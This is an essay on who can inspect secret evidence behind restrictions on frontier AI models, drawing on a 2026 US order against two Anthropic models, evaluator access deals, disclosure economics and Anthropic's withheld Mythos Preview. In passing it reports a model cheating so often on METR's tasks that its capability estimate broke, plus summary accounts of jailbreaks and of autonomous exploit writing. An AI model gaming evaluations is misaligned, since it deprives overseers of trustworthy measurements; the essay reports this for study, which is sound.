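# Secret evidence and public authority in frontier AI governance: who can inspect the grounds for a restriction, and who decides

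## Who holds the evidence, who decides, and why some of it is withheld

Companies and governments sometimes restrict an advanced AI system because of evidence that they keep wholly or partly secret. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had provided evidence only verbally. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

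A restriction here is any decision that limits who may use, release, study or train an AI system. The question is who can inspect the evidence for a restriction, who has the right to impose it, and what happens to accountability when those are different people. In that case, whoever has formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, may lack real authority, which is effective control over it.

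### What each group can inspect

Evidence about a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time) takes several forms. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and try to remove its safeguards, the filters and refusals meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Internal test results record what the model did when its developer tested its limits. Reasoning records, or chains of thought, are the text a model produces as it works through a task, before its final answer. Usage logs show what customers and the company's own staff did with the model. Published reports and the product itself are also evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, lists more than thirty sources that an auditor might want. Many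 of them have little to do with the model, such as board minutes, approval emails, complaints and interviews with staff.

Developers hold nearly all of this. Everyone else depends to some degree on what developers choose to share.

CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in the United States and UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) in Britain test models for their governments under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on websites for its user. It gave UK AISI much more, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*: internal policy documents, model variants with some protections lifted, and access to chains of thought. Authorities can also receive evidence that the developer has never seen. In the June case, an unnamed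 official, whose words reached the Miami Herald at third hand, said that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (bypassed its safeguards).

Trusted partners are organisations that get a model earlier, or in a fuller version, than the public does. OpenAI released its Astra model to a limited number of organisations before its ordinary subscribers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Partners can probe the model, but early access does not by itself give them the developer's test results or logs, so they may find a flaw and be unable to tell how common it is.

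Independent evaluators' access to models varies widely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels: black-box access (sending queries and reading the output), grey-box access (a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words) and white-box access (the whole system, including the ability to retrain it). They report that evaluators often get only black-box access, and only for days. The AI safety group Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

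Some evaluators have since had more access. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the finished model, a "railfree" variant without the usual guardrails, raw chains of thought and written answers to a questionnaire. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November OpenAI offered four outside groups source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the researcher Sydney Von Arx objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal messages,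 and only two seem free to talk to employees.

Access does not guarantee an answer either. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

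The public can inspect the product and whatever the developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index used new indicators and a different set of companies, but some companies had stopped disclosing things they once disclosed. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. Most published safety test results, but often with too little detail about the method for outsiders to repeat the tests.

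### The information gap in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the information gap between developers and outsiders as a central obstacle to managing AI risk. The report surveys the science, and its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, and much of that information never leaves the company. Leading companies also run systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell, so testing their public products cannot establish what their best models can do.

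Outsiders who cannot see the evidence about a leading AI model can hardly produce a substitute for it. In many sciences a sceptic can redo the work, but almost no one can afford to do that here. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year.

Bengio and colleagues call the result an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Secrecy makes this worse, because some of the evidence policymakers are waiting for may already exist in somebody else's files. New rules in China, the European Union and the United States on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers could help, though in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge their usefulness.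 The evaluator agreements of autumn 2026 have since given a few dozen specialists at most better access to the evidence, and the public benefits only as far as those specialists are allowed to publish.

### Four reasons for withholding

Some material would help an attacker. Developers already leave details of how someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons out of their reports, as Brundage and colleagues note. A working jailbreak is similarly dangerous to publish, but this danger is often temporary. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and used them to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and later described them in public. Where a repair exists, a short period of secrecy is enough. A method for making a pathogen more lethal has no such repair, so delay alone would not make it safe to publish. The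 risk of helping attackers is also a poor reason to hide a model's flaw from its developer, who is usually the one able to fix it.

Material is classified when a government formally decides that disclosing it would damage national security, and only people with clearance may read it. The content may be quite ordinary, while the way the government learned it is sensitive. The natural remedy is to have a cleared reader review the material or to provide an unclassified summary. But the government that decides what to classify may also be the body whose decision is in dispute. An appeal to national security should not automatically be treated as a claim that material is classified. Anthropic's statement on the June order mentions national security but not classification.

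Developers keep trade secrets to protect them from competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that even a model's output probabilities may let an outsider work out its size. They also list protections that other industries use routinely, including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire and supervised reading rooms. An evaluator who works for several developers could still carry know-how from one to the next. But commercial value seems a weak reason to refuse a court or a regulator, since neither competes with the developer.

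Finally, some records are private, such as customers' conversations, or legally privileged, such as a company's exchanges with its lawyers. Developers can often remove names from usage data or report only totals. These methods don't work for privileged records, because privilege protects the communication itself, so disclosure usually requires the client to waive the privilege.

A reader who learns only that something is missing cannot tell which reason applies. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate grounds for keeping training data confidential, including security and intellectual property, but observe that confidentiality can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Contracts tend to list several grounds together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo's terms with OpenAI let OpenAI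 withhold information for technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. A company could easily cite at least one of these grounds to withhold an embarrassing finding.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how weak the protection for an evaluator's conclusions can be. METR and OpenAI had informally agreed that OpenAI would review the text for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But formally, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It had this power because it had a reasonable claim to protect some of the facts.

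Later agreements try to close this loophole. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redaction affects its argument. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, provided it does not reveal what they covered. Such terms work only if someone outside the company reads both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR has already had such access for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on a copy of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public version.

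### Where secrecy breaks accountability

In the 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, and the forum can question the actor and pass judgement. The forum need not punish anyone, but it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than openness. Under it, publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to examine them.

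Complete secrecy stops this process at the start. Partial secrecy is more common and, I would suggest to no one's surprise, harder to notice.

When a developer or an agency issues a summary, it appears to have met its duty to inform. But the forum can't question the summary properly without the underlying material, which it needs to judge whether the summary is adequate, or even to know what to ask. Any consequences that follow are based on guesswork. In the June case, the consequences came first, and Anthropic lost the use of two products before it had the objection in writing.

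Secrecy also divides the three steps among different bodies. An evaluator with confidential access can obtain information and ask questions but cannot penalise, while voters and customers have some power to penalise but very little information. Bovens does not think such a division rules out accountability. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings either, and leave that to parliament, but those they scrutinise are obliged to answer them. Voluntary AI evaluation lacks that obligation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), yet each could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of any of it. METR also admitted holding back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and said that its need for good relations with the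 companies had affected its judgement calls.

A company restricted by a government order lacks access to the evidence behind it, whereas a developer that restricts itself has the evidence and makes the decision. OpenAI restricted itself in August 2026, when tests indicated that Astra could have advanced cyber capabilities. The computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week, while other models received more, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A US official confirmed that the letter for the June order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

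| Kind of restriction | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | Who bears the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer limits work on its own model (Astra, August 2026) | The developer, and any evaluators it admits | The developer | Its own researchers, and customers if release slips |
| Developer releases a model to trusted partners first | The developer; partners see the product | The developer | Everyone outside the chosen group |
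| Developer leaves dangerous details out of its reports | The developer, and readers it selects | The developer | Outside researchers and the public |
| Developer holds or changes a product after government testing | The developer and the testing body | The developer, under a voluntary agreement | Users, who see only the finished product |
| Government orders access suspended (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Officials; reportedly another company; the developer in part | The Commerce Department | The developer and all its customers |

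## How withheld evidence changes who really decides

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had the right to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An unnamed official reportedly said the department acted on another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos. If so, the department's control over the outcome depended on how much it could find out for itself.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem mathematically for firms. The idea comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who noticed that a bureaucracy's staff can control much of what it does without owning any of it. Top executives often approve whatever a division proposes because the division knows more than they do. Much the same can happen between a government department and the body that tests AI models for it, or between a regulator and a developer.

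### When the informed party decides

The model has two players. The authority has the right to decide, and the informed party investigates and makes a proposal. Before anyone investigates, all the options look alike. For each player, at least one option would be very bad, so a player who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

The authority learns the facts with probability E and the informed party with probability e. Each can raise its probability by working harder, but the effort itself lowers its payoff. The number a, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree. If the informed party gets its favourite option, the authority can expect a fraction a of the benefit it would get from its own favourite.

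An authority chooses for itself if it has learned the facts. Otherwise it accepts the informed party's proposal, because the proposal benefits it on average and its own guess might be disastrous. So the informed party really decides when only it knows the facts. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the authority learns the facts and e is the probability that the other party does.

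Suppose E is 0.1 and e is 0.9. The informed party's proposal decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. The authority makes its own choice in 10%, and in the remaining 9% neither player knows anything and nothing happens. If E rises to 0.5 and e stays the same, the informed party's share drops to 45%, even though the authority's formal powers haven't changed.

How much the authority should mind depends on a, the chance that both players prefer the same option in the simplest version of the model, where only two options are worth considering. When a is 0.9, the authority would have chosen differently, had it known the facts, in about 8 of the informed party's 81 percentage points. When a is 0.5, it would have chosen differently in about 40 of them. A government testing body probably wants much the same things as the department it advises, but a company that reports a flaw in a rival's product has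 an obvious interest in a severe response.

The authority may not gain by learning as much as it can, because e may fall as E rises. The informed party works to find things out partly because it hopes to get its way, and a well-informed authority will often overrule it. In the model, the informed party's benefit from a little more effort is proportional to 1 − E, so it shrinks by almost half when E goes from 0.1 to 0.5. If the cost of effort is proportional to the square of effort, and is scaled so that e is 0.9 when E is 0.1, then e falls to 0.5 when E is 0.5.

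| E | e | Authority chooses | Informed party's proposal decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Whether the authority is better off in the last row than in the first again depends on a. With a at 0.5, its expected benefit rises from about 51% to 63% of the maximum, before subtracting the cost of its own investigation. With a at 0.9, the benefit falls from 83% to 73%, so an authority that trusts its experts can lose by checking their work too closely.

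The informed party also chooses whether to help the authority learn. Helping makes the authority more likely to investigate successfully and choose for itself. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate shares what it knows only if the authority's favourite option is worth more to it than a fraction e of the value of its own favourite. When e is 0.9, few subordinates would share. If nobody can overrule the informed party, a better-informed authority is no threat to it, and in the basic model it always gains from sharing. Developers may therefore tell less to an office that can overrule them, which is an argument both for the voluntary agreements under which government bodies now test models and for making disclosure compulsory once such an office gets real powers.

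Urgency also shifts control towards the informed party. If the authority can start investigating only after it receives a proposal, and loses part of the benefit by delaying, a shorter deadline makes it check less thoroughly. If the two parties' interests are close enough, it doesn't check at all. An informed party with different interests might hold back its proposal until little time remains, although an authority that expected this would be suspicious of late proposals. Reports of a working attack on a model are nearly always urgent, so officials will probably accept many of them on trust.

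An uninformed authority can have more power than Aghion and Tirole's model implies. They point out that its formal power becomes useless in the model only because they assume that no proposal it might receive would harm it. If one of the plausible options would harm it, the authority can refuse to approve anything until the informed party provides checkable evidence ruling that option out. Medicines regulators do roughly this when they keep a drug off the market until its maker supplies trial data.

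Who really decides therefore depends a great deal on what happens by default. If a developer may sell a model until someone orders otherwise, real authority tends to go to whoever brings alarming evidence. It tends to go to the developer if release requires approval, because the developer supplies most of the evidence that the model is safe.

Closer supervision does not always reduce effort, either. In cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, and more checking improves behaviour. Supervision of AI developers is partly like this. Officials can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without worrying about discouraging it, but they depend on its initiative to look for dangers that nobody has described yet. Even in that search, effort may fall less than the model implies, because developers also have commercial reasons to know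 what their products can do.

### What silence reveals

An authority or a sceptical public that cannot see the evidence might infer that it is unfavourable because it was withheld. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how this can work. In one example, a salesman can show buyers true information about a product or withhold it. Buyers correctly assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

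Suppose a holder of evidence wants an audience to believe a claim, such as that a restriction is necessary or that a model is safe. The evidence supports the claim with a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The holder can't fake evidence and wants the audience's estimate of that strength to be as high as possible. If every holder stayed silent, the audience would estimate 0.5, so anyone with evidence stronger than 0.5 would do better to publish it. The audience would then estimate 0.25 for those who stayed silent, so everyone above 0.25 would publish too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only a holder with worthless evidence has nothing to gain by publishing.

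*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) recounts Robert Verrecchia's 1983 result that company managers who face a fixed cost of disclosure will publish only news favorable enough to pass a certain threshold, and that a higher cost raises the threshold.

Suppose a holder loses c by publishing, measured in the same units as the strength of the evidence. A holder with evidence of strength s then gets s − c by publishing. If everyone below a threshold t stays silent, the audience will estimate the silent cases at their average, t/2. A holder exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c. When c is 0.1, the weakest 20% of holders stay silent, and when c is 0.3, the weakest 60% do. When c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

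When c is 0.3, the audience assumes that every silent holder has evidence of strength 0.3. This overrates a holder whose evidence has strength 0.05 and underrates one whose evidence has strength 0.55. The audience is right on average, but it cannot tell the two holders apart. Real danger in publishing therefore lets holders with weak evidence go undetected among those with strong evidence, and more of them can do so as the danger grows.

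Assuming a fixed cost of publishing probably understates the problem for AI, because holders of the strongest evidence would still publish. The strongest evidence, such as a working attack, may be the most dangerous to release. Suppose that publishing is free for most holders but impossible for the top 8%. The weakest 32% will then stay silent too, because the audience estimates every silent case at 0.32. Of the silent holders, four in five have weak evidence and one in five has some of the strongest.

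Vague evidence is also easier to withhold. Richarson describes a later result of Verrecchia's in which the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. An agency that has measured how often an attack succeeds should find it harder to stay silent than one with only a general worry.

Unravelling also fails when outsiders don't know whether any evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. If investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report.

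Suppose evidence is rated on the same scale of 0 to 1 and publishing it is free. If the audience believes there is a 75% chance that the holder has any evidence, and treats a case without evidence as average, holders whose evidence is weaker than one third will keep quiet. If the audience puts that chance at 96%, only those below one sixth will. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, similarly found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has received information. This suggests that if developers had to publish a list of the tests they had run, without any results, some would probably choose to publish results too.

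Different reasons for silence can distort an audience's view in opposite directions. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models firms whose investors have some private information. Shares in the model trade below their expected value when disclosure is costly, but can trade above it when investors doubt whether the manager knows anything. An observer who doesn't know why a government is silent may therefore not know in which direction to correct.

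These models fit restrictions on AI imperfectly. They assume that the audience can verify what the holder publishes and agree on how strong the evidence is. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even an honest evaluator may be unable to put evidence on a single scale. The models also count only the holder's own losses from publishing, but a published attack method mostly harms other people. A careless company might therefore publish too much, and a cynical one might cite a danger to others that it doesn't take seriously.

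A more basic difficulty is that scepticism pushes the holder to disclose evidence only if the holder needs to convince the audience. A salesman does, because he needs buyers, but a government department can enforce an order whether or not the developer finds the evidence convincing. It therefore loses little if the developer takes its silence as a sign that the evidence is weak. Sceptical audiences can put pressure on the department only if a court, a legislature or the voters can impose consequences on it for a bad decision, which is the last part of accountability in Bovens's sense.

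The holder may also have options between silence and full publication. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) say in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that research on disclosure has neglected whom to tell. Evidence that would be dangerous to publish online may be safe to show to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, which lowers c.

### Judging experts who can't show their evidence

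If only a few experts see the evidence, everyone else has to decide whether to believe them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. He gave five possible grounds: the arguments the two experts offer, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts assess their competence (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

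Of the evidence laypeople use to judge experts, arguments suffer most from secrecy. Even in an open debate, laypeople can seldom check the experts' premises themselves, but Goldman thinks they can learn something by watching. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Secrecy hides the premises and also makes this indirect test less reliable, because an expert who leaves an objection unanswered may have no answer, or may have one that the law or a contract forbids them to give.

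Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert would endorse a warning 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the warning is true by four. If a second, equally reliable expert examines the evidence separately and agrees, the odds rise to sixteen times their original value. If he merely repeats her opinion, his agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman shows that his agreement also adds nothing if he follows her only some of the time, provided he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

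When evidence is secret, many people become followers of this kind. If ten officials have read only the same summary, their agreement adds little to the judgment of the person who wrote it, however senior they are. A layperson should give weight to agreement only from people who saw the underlying material and were free to disagree, and outsiders often can't find out who those people are.

Outsiders can still check a reviewer's credentials when the evidence is secret, but credentials show only general competence. They don't show whether she saw the whole file, or whether she had a week or a day with the model.

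Laypeople can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about the expert, and secrecy about the evidence need not hide those interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted anything, since the companies may have funded research on more promising drugs.

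With frontier AI, nearly everyone who can see the evidence has some stake in it. Developers want to sell their models, their rivals want to sell other models, and agencies may want to justify their powers. Even METR, which has no product to protect, needs good relations with the companies. A layperson can still compare the size of these interests and give extra weight to an expert who speaks against their own interest, as a developer does when it reports a serious flaw in its model.

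That leaves track records, which Goldman considers perhaps the best ground of all. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

Secret warnings can build a record like this only if the public eventually learns whether they were right. Restrictions also remove the test. If a government has a model withdrawn and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the withdrawal may have prevented the attack. Flaws that a developer can repair are more useful for building a record, because the finder can describe them after the repair and others can check the description. CAISI built a small public record this way with the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent.

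Goldman calls his conclusion decidedly mixed, and secrecy makes the layperson's position worse. Laypeople may need some expertise to apply his grounds, for instance to know which credentials matter or whether two laboratories are independent. He also had in mind two experts who could both examine the question. In a dispute over secret evidence, the layperson often has to choose between one expert who has seen it and several critics who haven't. Even if the critics are more honest and more accomplished, they may be wrong about this case.

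### Secrets that the public can debate

People who can't judge the evidence may still be able to judge the decision to keep it secret. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued in their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement* that a secret is defensible if citizens can publicly debate the decision to keep it. Thompson later wrote of "second-order publicity", meaning openness about a policy of secrecy rather than about the secrets themselves. The US government, for example, classifies documents under published rules.

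Gutmann and Thompson require that citizens know enough to start an argument. Their test is stricter than an older one from Immanuel Kant, who held that an action is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a hypothetical test might leave room for actual secrecy. An official could apply it alone and always pass.

For this reason they distinguish shallow secrets, which citizens know exist, from deep ones, whose existence is hidden. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for private disputes. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, adapted it to governments, where some people usually know a good deal about a secret while others know nothing. He treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and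 how early they learn it.

The sort of people who know a secret matters because colleagues tend to think alike. In Pozen's main example, the CIA plans to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only CIA leaders and a few White House officials know, hardly anyone is likely to object. Telling some Justice Department lawyers adds only a few more people, but their job is to enforce the law, and they may well try to stop the plan.

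By these measures, the secrecy around the June order was fairly shallow, since Anthropic had told the public that the order existed and that the detailed reasons were missing. The timing was worse, because the public heard of the order only after the government had decided. Secrecy can be far deeper when a developer makes a change after confidential government testing, because users may never suspect that anything changed.

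Pozen argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. Deep secrecy rules out the outside criticism that shallow secrecy only hampers, and it deprives officials of useful advice because outsiders don't know they have anything to contribute. The need for candour is a common excuse for secrecy, but it justifies hiding only what people said, not the fact that they met. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and they still seem able to speak freely. Deep secrecy may also lead to more dramatic leaks, since an unhappy insider has few colleagues to complain to.

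Thompson himself raised the serious objection that some policies fail if outsiders know about them even in general terms. Pozen accepts this for his example of an assassination plot, and gives the more sympathetic case of health officials who discover a new virus and fear that an early announcement would cause panic. Similarly, if an AI developer announces that its model has an unspecified weakness, attackers will know that it is worth searching for.

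Pozen answers that somebody has to weigh the risk of panic against the public's chance to take precautions, and that the people keeping the secret may not be the right ones to do it. Time limits on secrecy seem a better answer where possible, as with flaws that a developer can repair. The objection is much weaker as a defence of permanent secrecy.

Kitrosser (2007), in *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, argues that a secret's shallowness means little unless political checks are also available. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. Citizens may know that officials are withholding the grounds for a restriction and still have no way to find out whether those grounds are lawful. The case for public debate is stronger for governments, which act in their citizens' name, than for companies, whose secrets Pozen does not try to address.

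How deep a secret is also depends on how it is described. Americans knew during the Second World War that their government was developing weapons in secret, so in a sense the atomic bomb was a shallow secret. But hardly anyone outside the programme could have guessed what kind of weapon it was. Pozen admits that he has no general solution to this problem. A developer or an agency that wants to appear open can therefore announce that it sometimes withholds findings for security reasons. It can then call every secret it keeps shallow, though the announcement gives the public no real warning of any of them.

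## Companies that restrict their own models

When a developer gathers the evidence, judges it and restricts its own model, no outside body has the right to question the decision, so there is no forum in Bovens's sense. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to offer to the general public.

### What Anthropic said the model could do

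Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In their tests, it found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and often turned them into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, these skills were the main reason for withholding it.

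Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a similar system, and, with no help after the initial request, wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine.

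Carlini and colleagues also repeated an experiment with the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had removed the barrier that normally confines a browser's code. Nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models without them.

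No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. The company stated in the system card that the decision was not based on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, so there was no published test for when to lift the restriction. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it did not specify how well they had to work.

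Anthropic also used undisclosed evidence to dismiss a different danger. Its policy sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research so much that two years of progress take one. By its own index, its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic concluded that human researchers had caused the acceleration. It admitted that its most direct evidence, interviews with the people involved, was what it could least substantiate in public, though it gave external reviewers more detail. Secrecy can hide a company's understatement of a danger just as well as the exaggeration that critics of the Mythos announcement mostly suspected.

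### What it published and what it held back

Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Carlini and colleagues withheld their details. They described a few patched flaws at length, along with two attacks on Linux that the model had built from flaws patched more than a year earlier. They gave only totals and general descriptions for the rest, and conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

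As a partial remedy, they published hash commitments, short codes that prevent the owner of a secret document from later swapping it for another. Anthropic listed 15 of them in April. They covered, among other things, two attacks on web browsers, three flaws in cryptography libraries and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Carlini and colleagues noted that the codes don't prove what the documents contain, and that the documents could even be empty.

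By 2 November the ledger on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) held 7,349 commitments. Anthropic has withdrawn some entries and marked others as duplicates, so the total is not a count of confirmed flaws. The date beside each entry comes from the company's records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the code, so the date alone doesn't show when Anthropic had the finding. Anthropic explained in *About this dashboard* (2026) that three of its totals had fallen since October because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but an outsider could not have caught the error from the codes alone.

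The dashboard shows more clearly how much outsiders have confirmed. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, had said that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The total would support his claim if 94% of the remainder were also real, but the firms review serious-seeming findings first, so those reviewed aren't a random sample. The total also includes findings by other Claude models.

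Later evidence gave less support to the model's severity ratings. In April Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, deserved such a rating. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but anyone who took the April figure as typical would have expected many more serious flaws than the reviewers found.

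*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the system card contained no count of flaws, no list of public identifiers and no false-positive rate. The objection was reasonable in April. Anthropic has since supplied all three for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but not for the software its partners own.

### Who got the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It described a further group of over 40 only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. IAPS, the policy institute that published *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, calls this approach differential access. It is meant to let defenders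 use a capability before attackers have anything like it.

The selection became a little clearer in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. An organisation left out could compare itself with this description, but it could not check the estimates or appeal its exclusion.

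Unlike the public, partners could use the model themselves, but only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but didn't block any, so that its filters wouldn't interrupt legitimate work. Each partner could see what the model found in its own software, but relied on Anthropic's totals and what other partners chose to share to learn about the programme as a whole. In May Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. It gave no breakdown by partner, though it quoted results from a few, such as 2,000 bugs at the internet company Cloudflare, 400 of them serious.

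### Epoch AI's review

The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two months after the announcement. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached different conclusions about the two.

It measured models' ability to exploit flaws by combining about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index, and plotted the scores of successive models. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

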